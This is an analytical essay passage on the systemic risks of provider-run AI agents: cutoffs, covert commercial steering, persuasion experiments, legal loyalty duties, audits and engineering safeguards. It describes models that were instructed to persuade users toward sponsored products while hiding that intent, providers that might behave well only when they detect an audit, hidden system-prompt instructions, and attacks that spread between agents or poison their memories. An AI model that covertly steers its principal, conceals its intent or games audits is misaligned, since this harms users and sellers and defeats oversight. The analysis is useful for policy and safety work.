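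Using this power also weakens it over time by giving people a reason to find other suppliers. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school told Nolan that the June order might increase American leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, compares the order to Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which came when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The Obama administration responded with new safeguards and more openness, but European distrust lasted. Kerry counts about 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries to build AI under national control. These projects will take years to reduce American leverage much. One EU proposal, for example, aims to triple the bloc's data-centre capacity over five to seven years.

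### Good reasons to cut someone off

A provider needs to be able to stop agents quickly. If a criminal is using one to defraud pensioners, an attacker has hijacked thousands, or a model turns out to be dangerous after release, waiting a month for a hearing would mean more victims.

Even an accurate fraud check makes many mistakes when it covers millions of people. Suppose one in 1,000 of a provider's ten million users is a fraudster, and an automated check catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging one honest user in 1,000. If the provider suspends everyone flagged, it will suspend 9,500 fraudsters and 9,990 honest people. Having staff review the cases could reduce the harm, but during a sudden attack the reviews may have to come after the suspensions.

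Views on the government's power to restrict models are closer than the June dispute suggests. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Both mainly object to letting an official restrict a model overnight without publishing the evidence or the standard the model failed to meet.

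How much the provider switches off also matters. To stop a fraud, it has to prevent the agent from sending messages and spending money, but it rarely has to block access to the agent's records. The principal may need those records to pay the rent or to show that the suspension was a mistake.

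## The power to steer what agents choose

A provider can also use its power while the agents keep running. If it makes every agent slightly more likely to choose one seller, people still get their flights and suitcases, and hardly anyone has a reason to complain. Aggregated leverage is the influence a provider gains by making a small change like this across millions of agents.

### One purchase in fifty

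Suppose 100 million agents each spend $1,000 a year, or $100 billion in total. Changing 2% of their choices would move $2 billion from some sellers to others, while altering one in fifty of each principal's purchases. The average Muse purchase is over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). At that size, $1,000 pays for about five purchases a year, so each principal would have about one purchase altered per decade.

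If each altered purchase is worth 10% less to the principals than the one it replaced, they lose $200 million of the $2 billion, an average of $2 each per year. If the favoured sellers pay the provider 10% of their extra sales, the provider earns $200 million. The sellers who lost the orders may well be worse off than anyone else.

Agents still spend far less than this. Changing 2% of the agent orders Stripe recorded from Black Friday to Cyber Monday would have shifted only $400,000 in spending.

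A user would find it almost impossible to detect a small change in what their agent chooses. Suppose an agent normally chooses one shop for 30% of purchases, and the provider raises this to 32%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the user would need about 8,400 comparable purchases from before the change and as many from after it. A household that made 50 purchases a year would need 168 years of records from each period. At that rate, 100 million agents would make 8,400 purchases in under a minute, so the provider could measure the effect almost immediately.

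A few outsiders could detect it too. A card network sees purchases by several providers' agents and could compare them, and researchers could give an agent thousands of test tasks. Sellers who lost orders probably couldn't tell. If the $2 billion came evenly from all of them, each would lose about 2% of its sales to agents, which it could mistake for a slow month. The change would be much easier to notice at the winning shop, where sales to agents would rise from $1 billion to nearly $3 billion.

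### Seven ways to tilt a choice

If someone asks their agent to deal with a broken washing machine, the agent might go straight to a default supplier that the provider has chosen. Defaults are valuable because few people change them, which is why Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. Muse already processes payments through Stripe's Link service by default, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026).

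If an agent compares several shops, the provider can change their ranking. Position strongly affected what agents bought in the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built. A provider could therefore steer the purchase without changing the model, by sorting the list before the model reads it.

Transaction fees give the provider a reason to favor sellers that pay them, and to favor replacing a product over repairing it. With a 5% fee, the provider earns $30 on a new $600 machine but only $1.50 on a $30 part that fixes the old one.

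Advertising can influence the person or the agent. A labelled advert beside the agent's answer leaves the choice to the person, who can ignore it. A manufacturer that pays to be on the agent's shortlist has more influence, because the person may never learn that it paid.

The agent can also leave out options. OpenAI requires the user to approve every payment, which protects people from purchases they don't want. But this rule does little for someone who approves a $600 machine because the agent never mentioned the same one for $550.

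An agent can persuade a user without saying anything false. It might describe one machine as "proven" and its rival as "basic", or mention complaints about only one of them.

Finally, the provider can add a hidden instruction, such as one to choose a certain shop whenever its price is within 5% of the lowest. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee for making the change without approval, and the company removed it. Anyone who read the instructions could easily recognise that line, but a preference learned in training doesn't appear in a model's instructions.

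### How providers earn from agents

Meta plans to charge sellers a cut of the purchases Muse makes, and Constantin reports subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month for people who want more than the free version. *Meta's Muse AI*, by Sunny K S, quotes Zuckerberg telling investors in October that Meta would start making money from Muse "somewhat sooner" than it usually does with new products. He cited the cost of computing and the amount of shopping people already did with Muse.

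Osmonbekov reports that Meta earns "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user of its other apps, and that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more. At a hypothetical fee of 5%, a person would have to spend $6,000 a year for Meta to earn $300. Subscriptions would bring in part of that revenue, but a company with such a target has a reason to encourage people to buy more, whichever shops they use.

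Meta says that Muse contains no advertising and that what people tell it doesn't reach the company's advertising systems. Constantin points out that this will be "a policy rather than a property of the system" until the Confidential VM arrives. Neither promise covers how sellers' fees will affect what Muse recommends.

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. It had 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 by October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that ad revenue was running at $2 billion a year before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, though that pace may not last. The higher rate is only $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

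OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) says that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that they are labelled and separate from those answers, and that the company never sells users' data to advertisers. It also says that OpenAI keeps adverts away from topics such as health and politics. However, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches adverts to the current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to adverts, while advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks.

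These limits have some technical support. OpenAI uses one system to write ChatGPT's replies and another to choose the adverts, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model reads the conversation and suggests suitable adverts before an auction takes place. Separating the systems should stop a sponsor from changing a reply as ChatGPT writes it. It wouldn't stop OpenAI from training future models to steer conversations towards subjects that attract adverts, though there is no evidence that OpenAI does this.

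People with dots don't see these adverts, because OpenAI shows them only on its Free and Go plans, and dots require a more expensive plan. Free users would be a tempting audience for an agent that took advertising, since about three-quarters of their requests in September had nothing to do with work, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026).

OpenAI's earlier shopping feature shows how hard it is to separate a user's interests from a provider's. *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside a chat while the merchant paid OpenAI a small fee. OpenAI promised that the fee wouldn't influence which products ChatGPT showed. But when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this was for the user's convenience. Buying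 in one tap is convenient, but the ranking also moved sales to merchants who paid OpenAI, and nobody outside the company could tell how much each reason mattered.

OpenAI soon abandoned that approach, according to *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (Inquisitr, 2026). *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) explains that the replacement, ChatGPT Wallet, started in November and that OpenAI isn't taking a cut of purchases for now. The approval step may also be temporary, since *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants the agents to have more control.

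### What experiments show

The best evidence on commercial steering is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), in which 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so uninfluenced readers would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while others talked to one of five leading models.

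| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of a participant's guesses about promoted books that were right, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero. Compared with the 20% baseline, the openly persuasive models persuaded about half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored book to pick a sponsored one, and the models told to hide their intent persuaded about a quarter. Labels and a warning made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

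People may be easier to steer when they don't care much about the choice. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 instead of their book, more than 60% took the dollar. They would probably resist more when choosing a $600 washing machine, but the results still make a 2% tilt look easy to achieve. OpenAI reported in March that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. The results make that less reassuring, because trust is a poor test for steering that people don't notice. ChatGPT's adverts are, however, separate from its answers, unlike the promotion in the experiment.

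AI can also change opinions people care about more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On British political issues, the models shifted people's views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models were also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

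The models' advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

A provider's control over training matters because training can make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg's earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), covered nearly 77,000 people and 19 models. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring messages to the individual had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An agent with years of its principal's email could tailor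 its messages far better than the models in that study, so personalisation may have a larger effect with agents than it did there.

Agents have biases that a provider could exploit. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, cites evidence that agents choosing between equally useful software tools favour particular suppliers, and that a tool's position in the list also affects their choice. Agents don't automatically favour advertisers, though, and those that Allouah and colleagues tested were less likely to buy products labelled "sponsored".

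### What is known from real use

There is no public evidence that dots or Muse secretly favour sellers who pay. Dots have only been able to buy things since November, and Meta is still planning its fees, so there has been little time or reason for this to happen.

Research on real use is just beginning. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) tests the shopping advice that the main AI companies give in their consumer products. It notes that most earlier studies instead used questions written by researchers and connected to the models directly. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) looks at what people ask and how they respond to the advice. Conversation records can show that someone followed a recommendation, but not what they would have bought without it.

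Evidence that companies favour themselves when they control a ranking is better for older technology. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own price-comparison service in search results. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. The investigation took nearly seven years and examined about 1.7 billion searches. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Anyone could see Google's results page, but an agent compares shops out of sight.

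### One company on both sides

Meta wants Muse to deal with businesses' own agents instead of their websites. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is developing a standard for this, the Personal Agent Protocol, with partners that include Shopify and Walmart. If Meta also ran a business's agent, it would be working for both the buyer and the seller.

Suppose someone will pay up to $9,000 for a used car and the seller will accept as little as $7,000. Normally neither knows the other's limit. A provider that runs both of their agents knows both limits, and could save everyone time by proposing $8,000. But if it charges a 5% fee on the price, it earns $350 if the car sells for $7,000 and $450 if it sells for $9,000. The provider could therefore earn up to $100 more by pushing the price up, which could cost the buyer up to $2,000.

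A provider could also learn a lot by combining its users' plans. If 300,000 people ask their agents about travelling to the same concert, the provider knows about the demand before the hotels do. It could sell that forecast, or book rooms first and resell them. Stockbrokers break the law if they trade ahead of their customers' orders, but no equally clear rule covers hotel rooms. OpenAI's privacy promises restrict what advertisers see, which is separate from what OpenAI itself can learn from its users' combined plans.

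Something similar has happened in online shopping. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that Amazon employees had used data about independent sellers to develop Amazon's own products. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that it wouldn't use sellers' private data to compete with them.

### Agents that answer to their users

The best-known alternative comes from *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025), which divides agents by whose interests they serve. A platform agent serves the company that runs it, which acts as a middleman between buyers and sellers and takes a share from them. An agent advocate represents only its user, as a lawyer represents a client. It would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so the company that built it couldn't watch or redirect it.

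Kapoor and colleagues think advocates need capable models that anyone can run, because a company that rents its model from a platform could lose access when the platform changes its strategy. They also call for public computing power and common technical standards. Each agent would carry a credential that identifies who is responsible for it and perhaps certifies its loyalty. Clearinghouses, similar to the systems that process card payments, would check transactions for fraud and for collusion between agents.

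Advocates would also need access to shops and websites that may not want them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that people entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. American law is uncertain, but a preliminary ruling in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity suggests that an agent may need the website's permission as well as the user's. A provider with a large share of customers can negotiate that permission more easily than a small maker of advocates can.

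Kapoor and colleagues say their proposal would improve on the default "platform agents" without making anyone worse off. That claim seems too strong, because a user could lose the security team and central repairs that a large provider offers. As they acknowledge, agent advocates also do little about shared failures, since millions of them could still run on the same free model.

### Loyalty and care in law

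The law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, says an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. Without the principal's consent, the agent can't take payments from the other side, act for the other side or use the principal's confidential information for its own gain. It must also pass on information the principal would want. A separate duty of care requires reasonable competence.

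These duties closely match the problems with steering. A secret commission breaches the duty of loyalty, and so does working for both buyer and seller without telling them. An agent that picks the top product only because it is at the top of the list is careless but not disloyal, although a receipt would look the same in either case. Courts can also make a disloyal agent hand over its secret profit even when the principal can't prove a loss. This would help with aggregated leverage, where the average loss is $2 and the provider's gain is $200 million.

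It isn't clear that the duties apply. The *Restatement* treats software as a tool, not a legal agent, so any duty would have to fall on the provider. The provider could reply that it only supplies a product, or that users consented when they accepted its terms. OpenAI made the first argument harder to defend by writing that ChatGPT acts for the user "just like a digital personal shopper would".

British car loans show both why duties of loyalty matter and how they can fail to apply. For years, lenders paid car dealers commissions that many buyers didn't know about, and some dealers earned more by setting a higher interest rate. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the dealers owed their customers no duty of loyalty, because they were selling cars in their own interest. It still found one loan unfair under consumer credit law. The Financial Conduct Authority then estimated that about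 14 million agreements since 2007 had been unfair, and proposed compensation averaging about £700 each.

### Checking an agent's loyalty

An auditor can test whether payment affects an agent's choice without knowing which washing machine is best. The cleanest test is to give the agent the same task many times, randomly change which seller pays a fee, and compare the results. Detecting a rise from 30% to 32% in how often the agent picks a seller when that seller pays takes about 16,800 runs. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per run, the test would cost $1,680, which a university or a consumer group could afford.

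A realistic test is hard to run. In a real shop, only the provider can change who pays the fee, so the auditor needs its cooperation. The provider could also behave well only when it recognised a test, as Volkswagen did by programming its diesel cars to detect emissions checks, until regulators exposed the company in 2015. It might steer only people who never compare prices, and an auditor's new accounts wouldn't resemble theirs. Each new model would need a new test.

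*TourMart* (2026) is an early tool for this kind of audit, designed to measure whether commissions affect what AI travel agents tell customers. It has been tested only on agents built on two families of open models, Qwen and Llama, and experiments with human readers are left for later. Logs can also help, and Constantin reports that every action Muse takes is recorded, but these records may not show that a shop the agent never visited was cheaper.

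Providers may need an incentive to accept audits. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose that websites should have to admit agents that pass certification, but could still block the rest. Certification would require agents to be open to audit. Their reason is safety, since an agent's maker bears only part of the harm the agent causes and so spends too little on preventing it. If the certificate also covered loyalty, a provider that refused to be checked would lose its guaranteed access to shops.

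### Who pays for loyalty

A loyal agent still costs money to run, and the people it protects may not want to pay. In the opening example, steering costs the average principal $2 a year. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, so a free agent that steers a little is the better deal for most people. Much of the harm falls on the sellers who lose orders, and they don't choose the agent. Sellers who pay fees may also raise their prices, including for people who don't use agents.

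A subscription doesn't guarantee that an agent will be loyal to its user, since the provider can charge sellers too. Charging every seller the same flat fee per order would remove the reason to favour one over another, though the provider would still earn more when people bought more. The provider could instead pass commissions on to the user.

Britain tried a stricter approach with financial advice. At the end of 2012 it banned investment firms from paying commission to advisers, so advisers had to charge their clients directly. This removed a conflict of interest, but many people with modest savings found the fees too high and went without advice. A ban on commissions for AI agents could similarly leave poorer users without an agent, unless somebody else paid. The public computing power that Kapoor and colleagues propose would cover some of the cost.

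Competition helps when customers can see what they are getting. A provider can advertise that it takes no money from sellers, and Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep adverts out of Claude. OpenAI also has a lot of subscription revenue to lose. If its 100 million subscribers paid an average of $8 a month, they would bring in $9.6 billion a year, over three times what its adverts were earning after Cyber Monday. Risking that revenue for secret commissions would be foolish, because several employees would know about them and any of those employees could reveal them.

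That argument is good against blatant steering but weaker against a small tilt that a company can describe as convenience, as with Instant Checkout. Customers can't reward a provider for loyalty they can't observe, and switching takes time and effort. Different models don't offer much protection either, since Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences in how well the five models steered people when told to.

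Competition between providers may even increase the fees sellers pay. If most people use one agent each, a shop can reach Muse's users only through Muse. Providers then compete for users by making agents cheap or free, and recover the money by charging sellers. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck, and adding providers doesn't necessarily remove it.

### Agents that bargain together

The same leverage could work in consumers' favour. Pattison and colleagues suggest that agents could find people with the same complaint and coordinate a response, such as leaving a company together. Someone who threatens to cancel a $60 monthly internet contract puts $720 of the supplier's annual revenue at risk. If agents made the same threat for 400,000 such households, they would put $288 million a year at risk, while a 10% discount for all of them would cost the supplier only $28.8 million a year.

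People tried this without agents in 2012, when the British consumer group Which? held an auction where energy companies competed for a large group of households. More than 280,000 people signed up, but only around one in eight switched. Agents could close much of that gap by filling in the forms, and they could repeat the process every year.

Large buying groups can also harm small sellers. A national internet company can survive a 10% discount, but a local plumber facing the agents of every household in town may have to accept whatever price they offer. If agents threaten to switch suppliers together, the rival supplier may also not have room for 400,000 new customers.

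The bargaining would also depend on the provider's loyalty to its users, because whoever runs the agents can influence which offer they accept. In the internet example, the discount would cost the supplier $28.8 million a year, so paying the provider $10 million to recommend against switching would be much cheaper.

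## Engineering ways to limit the damage

Engineers can reduce much of this harm, but a measure that reduces one risk can increase another. For example, a second provider on standby keeps someone's agent working through an outage but also gives attackers another way into that person's email.

### Switching a half-finished booking to a backup

Suppose an agent is rebooking its user's cancelled flight when its model provider goes down. It has sent payment for a $400 seat but has not received a reply. An agent from a second provider now has to finish the booking without buying the seat twice.

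The software that manages the switch can't run only on the first provider's computers, or an outage there will stop it too. It could run on the principal's phone or at a third company. In *ChatGPT Down?*, Ganglani (2026) describes the usual parts of such a system for businesses that rely on OpenAI's models. One is a circuit breaker, which counts recent failures and stops sending requests to a service that fails too often.

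Suppose the breaker trips when five of the last ten requests fail. If 1% of requests fail on a normal day, it almost never trips by accident. In a total outage, it trips after five requests. If only half of requests fail, any ten consecutive requests have a 62% chance of tripping it, so a partial outage can take a little longer to detect. Once tripped, the breaker sends an occasional test request to check whether the provider has recovered.

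A circuit breaker can miss a fault that looks like a normal answer, such as OpenAI's mistaken "over the limit" messages on 2 June. It would also miss a faulty update that makes the model give bad advice in prompt, polite replies.

Before paying, the software writes the planned purchase and a unique code, called an idempotency key, in a log that both agents can read. It sends the same code with the payment. If the payment company receives that code again, it returns the original result instead of charging the card a second time. Stripe and many other payment companies accept these codes. If the log shows that a payment started but not how it ended, the backup agent resends the payment with the same code to find out.

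Many purchases lack this protection. Most agent orders on Forter's network go through stores' ordinary web pages, which generally don't let a shopper attach a code. The backup would have to look for a confirmation email or a pending charge on the card, and ask the principal if it found neither.

The first provider may also recover while the backup is working, leaving two agents on the same job. To prevent this, the software can number each handover, and the wallet can refuse payments from an agent with an old number. This only works if the wallet doesn't depend on the failed provider. ChatGPT Wallet belongs to OpenAI, so an outage that stops a dot could also stop its wallet.

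If the old ticket is still refundable, the agent should buy the new ticket before cancelling the old one. An interruption between the two steps then leaves the principal with two tickets instead of none, though buying first ties up more money.

The backup model will probably perform worse. Suppose the main model gets each step right 99.5% of the time and the backup 98%. A booking with 20 steps then succeeds 90% of the time on the main model but only 67% on the backup. A sensible design would therefore use the backup for urgent jobs, ask for approval more often, and leave everything else, such as a refund request that can wait three hours, until the main provider returns.

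Postponing routine work also protects the backup provider from overload. If a provider with 53% of the computing load fails and only the most urgent 5% of its work moves, the load on its rivals rises by about 6% instead of more than doubling. But everyone has a reason to call their own errand urgent. Spare capacity is also scarce. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. Providers are unlikely to keep computers idle for a rival's customers unless somebody pays them to.

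### Why a second provider may fail too

A backup is most useful if it fails at different times from the main service. Engineers hoped the same would be true of the versions in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer follows the majority when the versions disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

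Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently, and on two of those tests eight programs failed.

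Choosing programs from different universities didn't prevent shared failures. One program from Virginia failed 323 tests, and one from California failed all of them too. The students seem to have found the same parts of the problem hard. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero.

A second program still helped a great deal. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a program picked at random failed about 700 of the million tests on average, while two picked at random both failed only about 13. Anyone who assumed the programs failed independently would have expected less than one shared failure on average, too low by a factor of about 36.

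The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson warned that it didn't show N-version programming was useless. Some supporters of the method criticised the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. Language models have since made it cheaper to write extra versions, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again. Versions written by language models may share even more faults than the students' did, because models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

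Outages at AI providers overlap too. If ChatGPT and Claude fail independently, Notebookcheck's downtime figures imply about three minutes of shared downtime in 90 days. On 3 September alone, their logged incidents overlapped by 78 minutes, though this overstates how long a user with both services had neither, because some Claude models kept working.

Switching to another provider's model is also little help if both providers rely on the same supplier and that supplier fails. In October 2025, an error at an outside supplier exposed a weakness in Anthropic's systems and disrupted Claude for two and a half hours, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*. Customers rarely know who these suppliers are, so they can't easily choose a backup that avoids them.

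A second provider kept for outages could also check the first one's purchases, and might find the same washing machine for $550 instead of $600. This is one of the few engineering defences against steering. But Reid and colleagues warn of "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of judging independently. The checking agent should therefore do its own search before it sees the first agent's choice.

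The extra way in that a backup gives attackers is harder to avoid. The principal's phone could keep the backup's passwords and tokens locked until the breaker trips, so a break-in at the second provider would usually expose nothing. But an attacker could trip the breaker by blocking the phone's connection to the main provider, and then deal with the weaker backup agent.

### A smaller model on the user's own device

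A model on a phone or laptop keeps running when the provider and its cloud company fail, and nobody can withdraw or change it remotely without the owner's permission. It still needs the internet to reach an airline, whose website must be working.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are fairly close to the leading closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, so public scores may overstate how well an open model would work as a backup.

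The strongest of these models don't fit on a phone. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, announced in July, beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, 175 times the 8-gigabyte limit that Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, sets for its phone benchmark. A company could run Kimi K3 in a data centre as a backup that Moonshot couldn't withdraw, but users would still depend on that company.

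Models small enough to run on a user's own device are much weaker, though they can now use tools. Hugging Face's *Deploy local agents everywhere with LFM2.5-2.6B* (2026) describes one that needs less than 2.5 gigabytes of memory. On an AMD processor it produces 113 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, so a 500-token step would take four or five seconds. Its maker says it competes with models four times its size on agent tasks. Google reports that its phone-sized E4B model scores only 42% on Tau2, a test of simulated customer-service work. A model at that level shouldn't rebook a flight by itself.

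In an outage, it could still show saved records, remind the principal of deadlines and draft messages for the principal to send. Someone who had forgotten which company insures their car could look it up.

Running agents on users' phones still leaves a monoculture if ten million phones carry the same model. Attackers can also download that model, and fixes reach phones more slowly than they reach a provider's own servers.

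### Memory and permissions that can move

Portability makes it easier to leave a provider that cuts people off, raises its prices or steers their choices. It also makes a backup more useful.

Facts are the easiest part to move, because any capable model can read a list with entries such as "never accepts store credit". Rules about what the agent may do are harder to move, because each provider's software enforces different ones. Unfinished jobs need a shared log like the one in the flight example.

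Copying an agent's permissions to a new provider may not work, because an email service issues an access token to one company's software and may reject it from another's. One solution is a permission store that the user controls, either on a phone or through an independent company. Each email or shopping account connects to the store once, and the store gives short-lived access to whichever agent the user currently uses. To change provider, the user changes one setting instead of reconnecting every account.

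In the earlier example, switching took 15 hours and cost the user $300. If portability cut the time to two hours, the cost would fall to $40. A user with a 10% chance of being cut off for refusing new terms would then have reason to accept only demands that cost less than $4, down from $30.

The store would be a valuable target, since a thief could get into every connected account at once. If one company ran it for ten million people, it would also become another shared layer that could fail. A store on each person's phone avoids both problems but makes a lost phone more serious.

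Moving an agent's memories to a new provider can carry over false ones. If an attacker has changed a delivery address, a complete export will include the false address. The new agent should therefore ask its principal to confirm imported addresses, payment details and standing instructions before using them.

### Separate groups and staggered updates

A provider can divide its agents into groups that share as little as possible. Ganglani lists this among the standard precautions as "bulkheads", named after the walls that stop one leak from flooding a whole ship. If a provider split ten million agents into 100 equal groups, each with its own database, servers and passwords, an overloaded database or a stolen password would affect 100,000 people. This requires more equipment and more engineering work, because each group needs its own spare capacity.

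The separation fails if one control system can still change every group, as Google Cloud's did in June 2025.

The provider can also update groups of users at different times. If a tenth of users always stayed four months behind, they would avoid even the slow faults that an ordinary staged rollout misses, as long as the faults were discovered within those four months. But those users would have a worse agent, and the provider would have to maintain both versions.

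Security fixes can't wait that long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report on fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. A Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's code is public, and attackers can't normally see a provider's code. But an attacker with accounts in both an early and a late group could compare how the agents behave with and without a fix.

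Dividing agents into groups slows an attack that spreads between them only if the groups also limit messages. An attack's branching ratio is the average number of agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. In their Theorem 2.21, Nagaraj and Lee add the ratio for technical links, such as shared passwords, to the ratio for messages that persuade another agent to act. If these are 0.8 and 0.4, engineers who check only the technical links will think the agents are safe, because 0.8 is below 1. The total is 1.2, so a large outbreak is possible and would reach 31% of the agents.

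That sum assumes that an agent fooled by a message can then spread the attack in both ways. If it can only pass on the message, only the larger of the two numbers matters, and the agents in this example would be safe. Nagaraj and Lee recommend using the sum because it gives an earlier warning. They also suggest that agents should be able to distinguish their principal's instructions from another agent's text, and that a request from another agent should never carry the principal's authority.

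### Random timing and limits on money

Random delays are a simple way to prevent crowding. The ten million agents that crashed the pharmacy's website all arrived at 8 a.m. If they had started at random times over an hour and each visit took two minutes, only about 333,000 would have been on the site at any moment, a third of what it can handle. Random delays also stop agents from overloading a provider when it recovers from an outage.

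Random delays work badly when being early matters. An agent that waits 20 minutes to buy concert tickets may get none, so a provider that adds delays will lose customers to one that doesn't. The seller can allocate tickets more fairly by collecting requests for an hour and drawing lots. Delays also don't help if everyone eventually makes the same choice. If two roads are equally good, agents should choose the road at random rather than the departure time.

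The simplest financial safeguard is to limit how much money each agent can move per day. With a limit of $1,000, the 400,000 agents in the earlier bank example could withdraw only $400 million on the first day instead of $4 billion, which gives the bank time to correct a false rumour. The limit also reduces theft, since an attacker who hijacked 10,000 of these agents could steal at most $10 million on the first day instead of $100 million. People buying a house would need an exemption, which attackers would also try to use.

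A provider could also track total withdrawals from each bank across all its agents and pause transfers when one bank's total reaches, say, ten times its usual level. The total can reveal a run that looks harmless from any single account. The pause would be another kind of circuit breaker, like the one on American stock exchanges, which normally halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day.

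Pauses can cause panic if people see them coming. China introduced a stock-market circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. It halted trading twice that week, and regulators suspended it on 7 January amid concern that investors were selling early to avoid being trapped. If only one agent provider pauses transfers, customers of other providers can move their money first, as can anyone who uses their bank's own app. If the bank is failing, anyone with uninsured savings is worse off for having waited. A provider that can pause transfers for safety also has one more way to cut people off.

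### Acts that nobody can undo

Backups and repairs don't help much once an agent has sent a private message to the wrong person or money to a thief. Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 2.11 deals with this kind of harm. It says that as the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average irreversible harm approaches

θφ₀ + θ · g · (φ − φ₀) · (1 − c₃) · p / (1−τ)

- θ is the harm from one irreversible act.
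- g is the share of agents exposed to a shared shock, such as a bad update.
- φ is the chance that an exposed agent commits the act during the shock, and φ₀ is the chance at other times or for an unexposed agent.
- c₃ is the strength of prevention, from 0 for none to 1 for removing all of the extra danger.
- p and τ have the same meanings as in the common-shock model, with p no greater than 1−τ.

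The proof is similar to the earlier one. With many agents, the average harm is θφ₀ on ordinary days. A shock adds θ · g · (φ − φ₀) · (1 − c₃), and shock days make up a fraction p/(1−τ) of the worst days.

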